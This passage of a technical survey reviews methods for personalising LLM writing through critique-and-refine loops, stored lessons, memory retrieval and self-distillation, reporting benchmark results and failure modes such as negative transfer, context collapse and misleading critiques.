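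A user's earlier texts can serve as a partial reference. They give the model something besides its own judgment to compare a draft with, though they don't contain the right answer to a new request. PerFine, the method in Maram, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization*, uses them this way for product and book reviews. Llama 3.1 8B writes the draft and Qwen2.5 14B critiques it. Both models see up to four of the user's past reviews and up to four reviews of the same item by other people. The critic comments on tone, vocabulary, sentence structure and relevance, and the writer revises the draft, for five rounds in all.

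In the main version, the critic also compares each new draft with the previous one and keeps whichever fits the user better. The scores below come from an LLM judge, Gemma 3 27B, which compared the result with the user's real review. Higher scores are better.

| | Yelp | Goodreads | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 0.496 | 0.534 | 0.525 |
| After five rounds of critique | 0.505 | 0.565 | 0.558 |
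| The same, keeping the better draft each time | 0.544 | 0.585 | 0.588 |

Keeping the better draft accounted for about 80% of the gain on Yelp and 40% to 50% on the other two sites. It lowers h in the revision formula, because a revision that spoils a good draft no longer replaces it, provided the critic detects the problem. The comparisons also increased the critic's token use on Yelp from 11,000 to 19,000 per review.

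Maram and colleagues also had Llama criticise its own drafts. The judge scored the resulting revisions higher than the first drafts, but lower than revisions made with any other critic, including a Qwen model of about the same size. On Yelp, the scores were 0.521 with Llama as its own critic, 0.531 with the small Qwen model and 0.590 with GPT-5-mini. Llama's scores could be low because it misses its own faults, but Qwen may also be the better critic. On METEOR, a measure based on matching words, revisions made with Llama's self-criticism scored higher than those made with the small Qwen critic on two of the three sites.

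The method also improved emails, though the evidence is thin. The test had only 27 requests, taken from the same collection of student writing that Cho and colleagues used for TICL. The average score Gemma gave the outputs rose from 0.450 to 0.470 when it compared them with the real emails, and from 0.691 to 0.693 when it compared them with the authors' past emails.

PerFine's results do not show how much the user's past texts contributed, because every version gave the critic either these texts or a summary of them. The summary worked about as well as the texts. The writing model had also seen the texts before its first draft, so the critique drew on no new information about the user and only gave the model another chance to use what it already had.

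### Revising with the true text in view

Patel and colleagues tested the effect of a full reference more directly. They gave a model a finished draft, the user's past texts, and the text the user had actually written for the same request. The model scored and revised the draft in one call, with instructions to match the real text's length but not copy its phrases. The control prompt was the same but without the real text and the instructions about it. Each comparison used nearly 500 requests. The table gives the ROUGE-L scores.

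| Model and task | First draft | Revised without the real text | Revised with the real text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, abstracts | 0.269 | 0.283 | 0.391 |
| DeepSeek, reviews | 0.167 | 0.163 | 0.253 |
| Grok, abstracts | 0.248 | 0.255 | 0.381 |
| Grok, reviews | 0.150 | 0.148 | 0.208 |
| GPT, abstracts | 0.214 | 0.223 | 0.232 |
| GPT, reviews | 0.149 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Revising without the real text as a reference changed the scores by at most 0.014. DeepSeek and Grok improved a lot when given the reference, so the gain came from the reference, not the second attempt. The GPT model hardly improved even with the reference, which suggests that a model that revises poorly can fail to use helpful information.

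Some of the improvement came from copying. In 57% of DeepSeek's revised abstracts, compared with 13% of first drafts, at least eight consecutive words matched the real abstract and appeared nowhere else in the material the model had received. TICL withholds the real text for the task the model is attempting, which makes its gains harder to achieve.

Better judgement alone would have helped very little here. Patel and colleagues' method produced three versions of each text, a first draft and two revisions. They had a judge that could see the real text pick the best version, which changed ROUGE-L by at most 0.008 compared with always using the last one. The versions were too similar for the choice to matter, and a much better text would have needed information the model lacked.

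Past texts can mislead a model about its own draft. After two revisions, the GPT model's reviews scored 1.91 out of 5 for formatting, compared with 3.36 when it wrote from the style profile without seeing the samples. The prompt presented each past review with labels such as "Rating" and "Product", and Patel and colleagues list removing traces of the sample format as future work. If the model copied such labels, its draft would have looked correct beside the samples, and the model would have missed the fault when assessing it.

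### Prompt rewriting with and without right answers

*PrefPO* compares judging with and without the correct answers on nine reasoning tasks. GPT-5 judged the answers GPT-4o gave with two different prompts. GPT-4o's average accuracy with the final prompts was 87.5% when GPT-5 had seen the correct answers and 83.9% when it had not. GPT-4o scored 71.3% with a plain prompt.

The two versions did about equally well on six of the nine tasks, so the other three account for the whole gap. One of these is to work out whom a pronoun refers to, as in "The chief told the counselor that they took the day off." On this task, the prompts reached 81.8% with correct answers and 67.7% without them. GPT-5 scored 72.0%, so it often could not tell which of two answers was right. Giving it more example questions helped when they came with correct answers but otherwise made no difference.

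The version without answers had two advantages that a model working alone would lack. The critic was a stronger model than the one it criticised. The paper also describes removing the correct answers only from the training examples, and the method still used the answers to a separate set of questions to choose the final prompt by accuracy. Without that step, the gap might be wider.

### When the verdict is wrong

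In TICL, the critic has access to the user's real text, but the model must still judge whether each draft is bad enough to store as a negative example. Suppose the model writes 28 drafts, of which 20 are bad and 8 are good. If its verdict step catches 80% of the bad drafts and wrongly flags 25% of the good ones, it stores 16 bad drafts and 2 good ones. This means 2 of the 18 examples under the heading "Stylistically Inconsistent Writing" are mislabelled. The model also discards 4 bad drafts that could have been useful negative examples.

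The proportion of mislabelled examples grows as the model improves, for the same reason that revision becomes riskier at high accuracy. If a later batch has 10 bad drafts and 20 good ones, the same verdict step stores 8 of the bad drafts and 5 of the good ones as negative examples. More than a third of the negative examples from that batch show the style the model should be using.

The reference limits the damage when a model wrongly rejects a good draft, because the critique can still describe a real difference from the user's text, such as a closing line the user would have left out. That advice may be worth following even though the label on the draft is wrong. Without the reference, the model would also have to invent a reason for the rejection.

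DITTO doesn't judge the drafts, so it would use all 28 as rejected examples, including the 8 good ones. But each label only ranks the user's own text above the draft, and that ranking can be correct even when the draft is good.

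## Choosing which lessons stay in the prompt

A critique can be right about one draft and still make later texts worse. Suppose Dana, who writes very short emails, asks for an email to a plumber and answers the draft with "Half this length, please. And don't mention the dog, he'll be at my sister's that day." Dana probably wants most emails to be short, but the remark about the dog applies only to that visit. A system that stores both requests may leave the dog out of Dana's next email to the vet.

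The lasting preference may also contradict an older note, such as one that Dana wants complaints to include every detail, and it is then unclear which note the model should follow. It adds another note to the prompt too, and models follow instructions less reliably as the number of notes grows.

Researchers call it negative transfer when a lesson from one task worsens results on another. A lesson can also help one model but not another, as Cho and colleagues found when GPT-4o and Claude used each other's TICL prompts.

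### Correct lessons that do harm

*STRATA* (2026) describes an extreme case from ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science. In one family of tasks, which requires finding a living thing, an agent without memory succeeded. An agent with the Hermes memory system retrieved a procedure for a similar-looking but opposite goal, followed it exactly, and scored −100 with one model and −80 with another. Linking opposed procedures, so that the agent also receives a warning and the right procedure, raised the overall ScienceWorld score from 78.7 to as much as 96.7. Concrete procedures are both more helpful and riskier than abstract advice because an agent can carry them out directly. The specific edits in a TICL critique probably involve the same trade-off.

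Other lessons go out of date. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) follows Claude Opus 5 through a game in which the controls reverse between some levels. In all three runs, the agent assumed that the direction from level 4 still applied on level 5, where it was wrong. The agent could not have found this problem by reviewing level 4, because the belief was true there. In two runs, it then rewrote its program to make the direction a setting to fill in each time, and on level 6 it found the right value within a few actions. In the third, it replaced the old direction with the new one and was wrong again on level 6. In the same way, a note that the length of Dana's emails depends on the recipient would last longer than one that fixes the length.

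True facts about a user can also make answers worse when they are irrelevant to the request. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models an average of ten stored memories along with a request from a different area of the user's life. For the median model, an irrelevant memory distorted the answer in 53% of cases. That figure overstates the everyday risk, because the researchers searched for cases likely to cause failures and counted a case as failed if one of its three answers went wrong. When they swapped the memories at random between cases, failures became 2 to 12 times rarer. The memories that cause failures are apparently those that look related to the request. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) reports the same pattern in coding agents, which sometimes took wrong assumptions from memories that only superficially resembled the task.

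Crowding is easier to measure. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models between 10 and 160 rules at once, such as words to include or an exact opening. With 80 rules, no model obeyed them all in one answer. This is a demanding measure, since a model that obeyed each rule 95% of the time would satisfy all 80 in under 2% of its answers if its mistakes were independent. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) scored each rule separately and found that GPT-4o mini could apply up to about 37 word-replacement rules at once with 95% accuracy. A full TICL prompt has up to 28 critiques, so with three or four edits in each it would contain about 100 instructions. Many would repeat each other, but their number may be one reason TICL failed with GPT-4o mini.

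Lessons can also help on tasks other than the ones they came from. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), lessons from an agent's failures on 16 tasks raised its success on 86 new ones by 9 to 17 points. They helped only where the new tasks still produced the kind of failure the lessons addressed.

### Splitting feedback into single rules

*Learning What to Keep* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SkillGrain, which sorts feedback before storing it. A model splits each piece of feedback into single rules and marks whether each one is useful for other requests. A program then adds only the useful rules to the user's "skill", a short text that goes into later prompts. From Dana's reply, SkillGrain should store "write half as much" and discard "leave out the dog".

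The researchers trained the model to do this with GRPO, in four steps:

1. The model reads some feedback and writes four alternative lists of marked rules.
2. A program builds the stored text that would result from each list and scores it.
3. Using the best of the four, the model writes four answers to the same user's next request, and the program scores these too.
4. GRPO changes the weights to favour the better lists and the better answers.

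The score for the stored text s is

$$R(s) = \frac{v}{|D|+1}\Big(\sum_{d \in D} c_d + 2^{-n}\Big)$$

D is the set of preferences that the program checks: length, use of the first person, and one habit of expression, such as using exclamation marks. c_d is 1 if the stored text handles preference d correctly and 0 otherwise, and n is the number of one-off details in the text. v is 1 if the model correctly decided whether to change the stored text, and 0 otherwise. If the model stores only Dana's preference for short emails, the score is (3 + 1)/4 = 1. Storing the remark about the dog as well gives (3 + ½)/4 = 0.875, and storing nothing gives 0. Even the small difference between 1 and 0.875 matters because GRPO compares the four lists with each other.

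Training also assigns credit within each list. If the model words a rule correctly but marks it wrongly, training rewards the wording and penalises the mark.

The tests covered five kinds of writing, two of which were absent from training. A program scored each text out of 100 by averaging four measures. Three measures compared the text's length, first-person words and habit of expression with the user's earlier writing, and the fourth penalised names and keywords carried over from other requests. Every method in the table included five of the user's earlier texts in the prompt.

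| | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stored rules | 70.38 | 73.11 | 77.02 |
| Raw feedback in the next prompt | 70.33 | 71.20 | 71.97 |
| SkillGrain's procedure by prompting alone | 69.40 | 70.90 | 77.24 |
| Training only the writing of answers | 79.97 | 82.20 | 85.47 |
| Strongest other method | 80.35 | 82.89 | 85.97 |
| SkillGrain | 81.96 | 84.02 | 87.29 |

Putting the raw feedback into the next prompt did not change one model's score and lowered the other two, another case of negative transfer. Asking an untrained model to split and sort the feedback lowered two scores and raised the third by only 0.22 points, compared with storing nothing. All three models are small, and a stronger one might sort feedback well without training, but Wang and colleagues did not test one.

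SkillGrain beat the strongest other method by 1.61, 1.13 and 1.32 points. Its lead over storing nothing was much larger, but most of that lead came from better writing. Training the model only to write answers, but not to choose what to store, produced more than four fifths of the gain on each model, partly because the training rewarded the same four measures that the test used.

The researchers also removed one part of SkillGrain at a time. The table shows how many points each removal cost.

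| Part removed | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting feedback into single rules | 3.03 | 1.80 | 2.06 |
| Training the model to update the stored text | 2.63 | 2.46 | 3.14 |
| Scoring the stored text directly, instead of by the next answer | 0.97 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Separate credit for wording and marking | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.54 |

Splitting and training matter most, while the finer details of the reward add less than a point each. On kinds of writing absent from training, about a fifth of the rules that the trained models marked as lasting were still wrong choices.

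In these experiments, the feedback came from a program rather than people. The program compared each draft with the four measures and listed the changes it needed, and Qwen3 4B turned the list into a paragraph. The lists always classed style changes as lasting and content changes as one-time. Real feedback doesn't always follow that rule. Dana might want a formal tone only for one letter to the bank, or want the children's names left out of every work email. SkillGrain would probably store the first request and discard the second.

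The method also has no way to retire a rule. In one published example, the model stored "Make the text longer with additional useful details." The rule corrected one short draft and gives no target length. It would stay in the prompt after the texts were long enough, and even after the user asked for shorter ones.

### How rewriting can erase lessons

Having a model rewrite all the notes after each task can reduce contradictions and clutter, but it can also make the agent perform worse. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, in which a model repeatedly rewrote an agent's notes. After 60 steps, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no notes.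 The researchers call this context collapse. This is a single example, but the risk exists wherever a model rewrites its notes after every session, as Claude did with TAHI's memory files.

ACE stores lessons as separate items, each with an identifier and counts of how often it helped or misled the agent. After each task, one model call extracts lessons from the attempt and another writes only the new items. An ordinary program then adds them to the list and merges near-duplicates, so no model rewrites the whole text.

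ACE raised the average of two success measures on AppWorld's normal test set from 53.3 to 70.3. The average reached only 56.9 when a model rewrote all the notes instead, so most of the gain depended on keeping what the agent had already learned.

The method also tolerated some harmful lessons. In one test, the researchers had a model add them while ACE learned to label figures in financial reports. The base model scored 70.7% and ordinary ACE 78.3%. ACE scored 76.1% with harmful lessons at every fifth step, but only 66.7% with them at every step.

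Without reliable feedback, small edits can preserve mistakes just as well as good lessons. When ACE learned during the financial test, it scored 76.7% if it was given the correct answer after each question and 67.3% if it wasn't, which is lower than the score with no notes. On AppWorld, where the agent can see whether its code runs, ACE worked almost as well without the correct answers.

ACE does not check for contradictions, which Zhang and colleagues leave as a possible extension. They also put the whole list into every prompt, whether or not an item applies, and argue that models can pick out the relevant parts of a long text. On the financial test, however, limiting the list to 10,000 tokens worked as well as allowing 100,000. *RIZZ* (2026) builds on ACE by keeping separate lists for different families of tasks. A lesson moves to the general list only after it has proved useful in several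 families.

### Retrieving lessons or rewriting them for the task

Systems can also store many lessons and select from them for each request. In *Retrieved In-Context Principles from Previous Mistakes* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo explained a weaker model's mistakes and wrote advice for avoiding each one. For every new question, a program found similar questions that the weaker model had got wrong and added the advice from those to the prompt, along with some general principles. Earlier methods such as LEAP had put the same principles into every prompt.

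This raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average over seven reasoning tests from 55.3% to 59.6% when the prompt had no worked examples, and from 61.1% to 63.6% when it had some. Advice chosen at random consistently helped less and was sometimes worse than none, so relevance mattered. But Sun and colleagues note that the method needs a teacher much stronger than the student. Part of the gain may therefore come from GPT-4 Turbo's knowledge of the subject rather than from the student's mistakes.

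Retrieval depends on similarity, which is an unreliable sign that a lesson applies. If "don't mention the dog" is in Dana's notes, a search is most likely to find it when Dana writes to the vet, which is when it does the most harm. A strict search also misses many relevant lessons. When Pulipaka and colleagues raised the minimum similarity from 0 to 60%, intrusions by irrelevant memories fell from 50% to 0, but failures to use relevant memories properly rose from 20% to 97%. When a language model chose the memories instead, intrusions fell only to 31%, but failures to use relevant memories rose only from 19% to 27%.

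A gentler remedy is to keep all the memories but change how they are presented to the model. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, grouped memories by area of life instead of listing them together. Their best format reduced intrusions by an average of 8.8%.

*Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes AlignXada, a method that rewrites a user's general profile for each kind of task without changing any model's weights. It resembles GEPA, except that it improves the instructions for editing profiles. Gemini 2.5 Pro edits the profiles for 20 example requests, another model carries out the requests, and a program scores the results. Gemini then revises the editing instructions based on the failures. After five rounds of revision,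 the method keeps the instructions that did best on separate examples.

The tests covered 39 combinations of 13 tasks and three models. Rewriting the profile gave better scores than the full profile in 33 of them. The average gain over all 39 was 3.82 points, and the rewriting kept 22.8% of the profile's tokens. Retrieving passages of about the same total length lowered scores by an average of 3.46 points.

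| Average change from using the full profile | Retrieved passages | Rewritten profile |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −3.59 | +2.27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −4.86 | +7.00 |
| GPT-5 mini | −1.92 | +2.19 |

The comparison puts retrieval at a disadvantage because the search only matched words. It could miss a note about an old injury that is highly relevant to a question about exercise if the two share no words. Each profile also combined the histories of two people from different datasets, which favoured any method that removes clutter. With profiles from a single dataset, rewriting gained only 1.30 points on one dataset and 1.69 on the other.

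Rewriting can lose or invent information, so Liu and colleagues checked the shortened profiles against the originals. The originals supported 97.5% of the claims in the shortened profiles. When an original contained the preference that a question depended on, the shortened profile kept it 83.3% of the time. But the originals contained that preference in only 34.0% of cases, and selecting or rewriting lessons cannot restore one that the system never stored.

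## Training a model on what it does after reading a critique

Even if a system selects its lessons well, the model has to read them again with every request. Several methods published in 2026 put the lessons into the weights instead. A model usually answers better after reading feedback on its failed attempt, so the model with the feedback in its prompt can act as a teacher, and the same model without the feedback is the student. Training adjusts the weights until the student gives much the same output as the teacher, so later prompts no longer need the feedback. Researchers call this self-distillation.

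### Scoring a failed attempt token by token

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO. It repeats these steps:

1. The student attempts a task several times.
2. A program checks each attempt and returns feedback, such as "division by zero" and the input that caused it.
3. The method builds a teacher prompt for each attempt. If the student has solved the task in another attempt, the prompt contains that solution. Otherwise it contains the feedback.
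4. The model processes the original attempt again under the teacher prompt and calculates how probable each token would have been. It does not write a new answer.
5. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

In one example, Qwen3-8B had to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." With this feedback in the prompt, the model gave a lower probability to the few tokens that made the function include n, and the probabilities of the other tokens hardly changed. The model had located the mistake without writing a critique or seeing a solution.

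Suppose a draft to Sam begins "Dear Sam," and the critique is "Open with the name and an exclamation mark." The probabilities below are invented, and each position has only one alternative.

| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token in the draft | "Dear" | "Sam" | "," |
| Its probability for the student | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Its probability for the teacher | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
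| Log of teacher's over student's probability | −2.48 | 0 | −1.39 |
| Alternative | "Sam" | "all" | "!" |
| The same log for the alternative | +0.86 | 0 | +1.39 |
| Contribution to the loss | 1.14 | 0 | 0.83 |

Training makes "Dear" and the comma less likely, makes "Sam" more likely as the first word, and leaves the second token alone. GRPO would give all three tokens the same score, and DPO would apply one label to the whole email. The loss adds up the differences at every position:

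$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\;\|\;\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here x is the task, f the feedback and y_{<t} the part of the attempt before position t. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. At the first position, the divergence is 0.60 × 2.48 − 0.40 × 0.86, or about 1.14. The bar over θ means each update treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed. Otherwise, training could also reduce the loss by making the teacher ignore the feedback.

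The teacher must also change slowly between updates. When Hübotter and colleagues used the student's latest weights as the teacher, accuracy on programming problems peaked at 36.1% and training eventually broke down. Accuracy reached 48.8% with a frozen teacher and about 50% with slowly changing ones. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar problem on chemistry questions, where a frozen teacher worked best and the fastest-changing one left the student less accurate than before training.

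### SDPO compared with GRPO

On 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 27.9% to 41.2% with GRPO and 48.8% with SDPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. Both methods trained the model on the same problems used for the final scores, with half of the tests available during training, so the results don't show how well it would solve new problems.

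Part of SDPO's lead over GRPO comes from the feedback itself. SDPO still did better when the researchers averaged its token scores into a single score per attempt, the kind GRPO uses. In the comparison between GEPA and GRPO, only GEPA, the prompt method, received detailed feedback. The SDPO result suggests that training would also have benefited from it.

In other tests, the only feedback was whether an attempt was right or wrong, so the teacher could learn only from the student's successful attempts. The table gives the best accuracy reached during five hours of training.

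| Task | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Qwen3-8B, SDPO | Olmo3 7B, GRPO | Olmo3 7B, SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 74.5 | 80.9 | 56.7 | 80.0 |
| Physics | 72.7 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 66.1 |
| Biology | 59.9 | 56.8 | 55.8 | 52.8 |
| Materials science | 77.1 | 78.4 | 75.0 | 79.1 |
| Tool use | 67.7 | 68.5 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

SDPO scored higher in seven of the ten comparisons and led by about 3 points on average, but Olmo's chemistry result accounts for about 70% of that lead. SDPO depends on the model's ability to use feedback in its prompt. It did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

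The student's results depended heavily on what the teacher's prompt contained. On the programming problems, the student reached 39.9% when the teacher saw only error messages, 42.6% when it saw only successful solutions, and 48.3% when it saw both. Adding the failed attempt lowered the student's score to 44.5%, because the teacher tended to repeat it. The smaller models that failed with TICL had a similar problem with the failed drafts in their prompts.

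One experiment compared putting feedback in the prompt with using the same kind of feedback to update the weights. Qwen3-8B had up to 2,750 attempts at each of nine very hard programming problems. It found a solution in 35.6% of cases with feedback from earlier attempts in its prompt, compared with 41.5% when it made independent attempts with no feedback. SDPO, which updated the weights after every 16 attempts, found one in 53.2%. The prompt filled up after about 1,000 attempts, and the oldest feedback then had to be removed. Nine problems is a very small test, and a prompt containing condensed lessons might have done better than one that accumulated raw messages.

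At first, the teacher could hardly ever solve these problems either, but it could recognise bad steps in an attempt, and that was enough for the student to improve.

### Training on the corrected attempt

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, have the model write a second attempt after reading a critique of its first, whereas the teacher in SDPO doesn't write anything. Training then makes the model more likely to produce a good second attempt when it sees only the original task.

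Each second attempt needs a weight that determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it. GRPO usually uses the attempt's score minus the group's average score, but this fails when the critiques work well. If 95% of second attempts succeed, all the attempts in a group of eight will succeed about 66% of the time. Every weight in those groups will be zero, and the model will learn nothing from them, even if its first attempts usually fail. Song and colleagues instead subtract the average score of the first attempts. If a quarter of those succeeded, each successful second attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each failed one gets −0.25.

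Another difficulty is that the model writes its second attempts after reading a critique, but training is meant to improve what it writes without one. The standard statistical correction multiplies each text's weight in the update by the text's probability without the critique divided by its probability with it. This ratio is a product over all the tokens, so if each of 200 tokens is 5% less likely without the critique, the ratio is about 0.00004. A few texts with large ratios can therefore dominate an update. The researchers found that dropping the correction introduced some bias but made training more stable and more accurate. Imitating only the successful second attempts also did worse, since it ignores the failures.

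The learner was Llama 3.1 8B, and a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters wrote the critiques. In the table, every model answers without a critique. Scores are percentages except for the stories, which an LLM judge scored from 1 to 10.

| Task | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO over both attempts | Feedback Descent | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (who is lying?) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 5.5 | 80.2 |
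| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 0.5 | 97.6 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 3.5 | 83.0 |
| MATH-500, after training on DeepMath | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 42.4 | 59.8 |
| Stories (LitBench) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.25 | 8.80 |

The fourth column shows ordinary reinforcement learning that rewards both attempts, with the critique in the prompt for the second. Except on Binary Matrix, this improved the first attempt little or no more than GRPO without critiques did, so a model can learn to use critiques well without learning to succeed when it has none.

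Feedback Descent, which changes only text, did not help with the puzzles but did almost as well as self-distillation on stories. GEPA's prompts had likewise helped more with searching than with competition mathematics.

Much of the information in these critiques came from a model about 30 times the learner's size. None of the methods compared trained on the larger model's own solutions, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain is ordinary learning from a stronger model. The wording of the critiques did matter, since self-distillation did worse on Knights and Knaves and mathematics when the critique contained only "correct" or "incorrect".

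Song and colleagues also tried training the model to predict the critic's comments alongside the usual reinforcement learning. This raised the score on Knights and Knaves to 88.0% and on MATH-500 to 63.6%, but the model's stories scored lower than they did with self-distillation. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) supports a similar addition when training agents, for which self-distillation alone brought only modest gains.

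### When almost every attempt fails

An error message shows the teacher that an attempt failed but may not show the reason. This matters less when the student sometimes succeeds, because the teacher can then compare the failure with a working solution. In *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested SDPO with one attempt per task instead of eight, so the teacher had no solution from another attempt to use. SDPO's accuracy at labelling figures in financial reports dropped substantially.

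RESD adds a reflection step in which the model writes down what probably caused a failure and how to avoid it. The model also adds reusable lessons to a "playbook", much like ACE's list, and marks existing lessons as helpful, harmful or neutral. The teacher reads the reflection, the playbook, the feedback and any earlier solution to the same task.

| Task | Untrained | SDPO | RESD |
|---|---|---|---|
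| Manufactoria: programs that recognise patterns | 0.4 | 1.0 | 35.8 |
| Simulating bouncing objects, easy | 0.0 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| Simulating bouncing objects, medium | 1.0 | 2.0 | 7.3 |
| Labelling financial figures | 39.3 | 40.9 | 53.7 |

The figures are the percentage of tasks where the output passed every check. The large gain is on Manufactoria, while RESD still failed more than 90% of the simulation tasks. On the financial task, a version of SDPO that also trained on successful attempts reached 50.3%, so most of the apparent gain there came from training on successes.

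Removing the reflection lowered the share of individual Manufactoria checks passed from 77.0% to 51.4%. Removing the playbook lowered it to 60.7%, and removing the stored solutions lowered it to 60.2%. The model wrote the reflections itself, so their only outside information came from the error messages. They apparently helped by stating a correction that the teacher would otherwise have had to work out while scoring the tokens. Written explanations did not help when Alazraki and colleagues included them in prompts, but those prompts already contained the correct answers.

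One Manufactoria task was to accept any sequence of coloured symbols containing BRBR. The first program failed to run because it referred to a state that did not exist. The second rejected sequences that began with other symbols, so in its reflection the model advised skipping symbols outside the pattern. The third program then ran forever on some sequences because it kept trying to skip symbols after none were left. In its next reflection, the model limited the advice to sequences with symbols left, and the fourth program passed every test. The original advice was too broad, and the model could correct it only because the tests exposed the problem.

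RESD improved faster than GRPO early in training, using one attempt per task instead of GRPO's eight. Later it became less stable, and its accuracy started to fall on the easy simulation task. Zhang and colleagues suggest using RESD until the model succeeds fairly often and then switching to GRPO.

### Reflections without the answer

Giving the model a reference answer can make its reflection more accurate, but the reflection may then simply reveal the answer. *SimuAgent* (Liang and Zhao, 2026) addresses this risk in training an agent for Simulink, a program in which engineers build models of physical systems from connected blocks. The agent attempts each task eight times, the first four normally. After each failure, it receives the reference answer and writes up to 150 words on which step or tool probably caused the difference. It must not mention the reference answer, and it must write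 "None" if it has no reasonable idea. A keyword filter removes leaks, and the other four attempts start with one of the remaining reflections in the prompt.

GRPO then trains on all eight attempts. The reflections stay in the prompt while the model learns from the attempts they guided, so this is not self-distillation. Liang and Zhao therefore use reflections less often as training goes on. The agent completed 51.9% of the test tasks this way, compared with 48.8% without reflections. Using reflections throughout training lowered the result to 46.3%, probably because the model came to depend on them and did not have them in the test.

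A keyword filter can catch a number in a critique more easily than a hint. For example, "You forgot to ground the second sensor" doesn't state the complete answer, but it may reveal the only connection missing from a diagram.

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SRPO*, use shorter reflections and no reference. The model sees its attempt and whether it succeeded, then writes a "patch" of two to five bullet points. The teacher reads the patch before the original question, and scores a fresh attempt by the student token by token. With Qwen3-8B, this reached 73.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 68.0% for GRPO, and 64.7% on a simulated shopping task, compared with 51.2%. The researchers also changed what the teacher read:

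| Text before the question | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| A patch for this problem | 73.3 |
| The same patch with its sentences in random order | 66.8 |
| A patch for another problem | 66.5 |
| General advice | 67.8 |
| "Correct" or "incorrect" only | 67.2 |
| No reflection | 65.8 |

A patch for the wrong problem gave almost no improvement, so the gain did not come from adding more text. But the paper also reports that reordering a few bullet points removed most of the gain, which is hard to explain. It gives the starting model's AIME score as 60.0 in one table and 45.0 in another, so its exact figures may be unreliable.

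One of the published patches works out the area of a triangle and gives the result, 6. A teacher that has read this can favour every token leading to 6, and the student may learn the answer to that problem without learning how to find it.

### What happens when the critique is wrong

Liu and colleagues found that about 42% of the unhelpful reflections gave generic advice, 35% misidentified the mistake, and the rest concerned problems beyond the model's knowledge. Removing the 8% of reflections rated least helpful and retraining changed the AIME score by only 0.3 points. The researchers' explanation is that a useless reflection barely changes the teacher's probabilities, so it has little effect on training. If so, vague advice does little harm, but a specific and wrong critique can change the probabilities a great deal.

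Suppose Dana signs almost every email with "x", but the model sees one exception and wrongly concludes in its critique that she never does. With that critique in its prompt, the teacher lowers the probability of "x" from 0.9 to 0.1. SDPO and SRPO would train the student to do the same, because their losses measure only how far the student is from the teacher. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that misleading feedback may prevent SDPO from learning. Song and colleagues' method has a partial safeguard because it scores the second attempt. If that attempt scores below the average first attempt, training makes it less likely. Scoring Dana's emails would require a reference or a judge.

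Training can also go wrong when the teacher really is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that moving towards a better teacher can lower the student's average score. Take three possible answers worth 1, ½ and 0 points:

| | Right (1 point) | Half right (½ point) | Wrong (0 points) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 2% | 49% | 49% | 0.265 |
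| Teacher | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.350 |

The student almost never gives the right answer, so a small update using the loss above hardly makes that answer more likely. The update mainly replaces half-right answers with wrong ones, so the average score falls. Training would have to continue much longer before the right answer became common enough to make up for the drop.

*Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?* (2026) reports that the agents often searched better with feedback in the prompt, but the students did not reliably learn to do the same without it. The students' reasoning and searches settled into templates that had little to do with the question. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) finds that the usual training can also transfer preferences of the teacher that the feedback did not call for, while leaving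 much of the advice unused. For example, if a teacher reading "cut the greeting" also preferred longer sentences, the student could learn to write longer sentences too.

If training succeeds, it saves tokens on every request and removes the limit on how many lessons fit in a prompt. A general lesson about programming can help all users without any text about each user. Like DITTO, these methods require access to the model's weights and would need a separate adapter for each person's style, which none of the papers tests.

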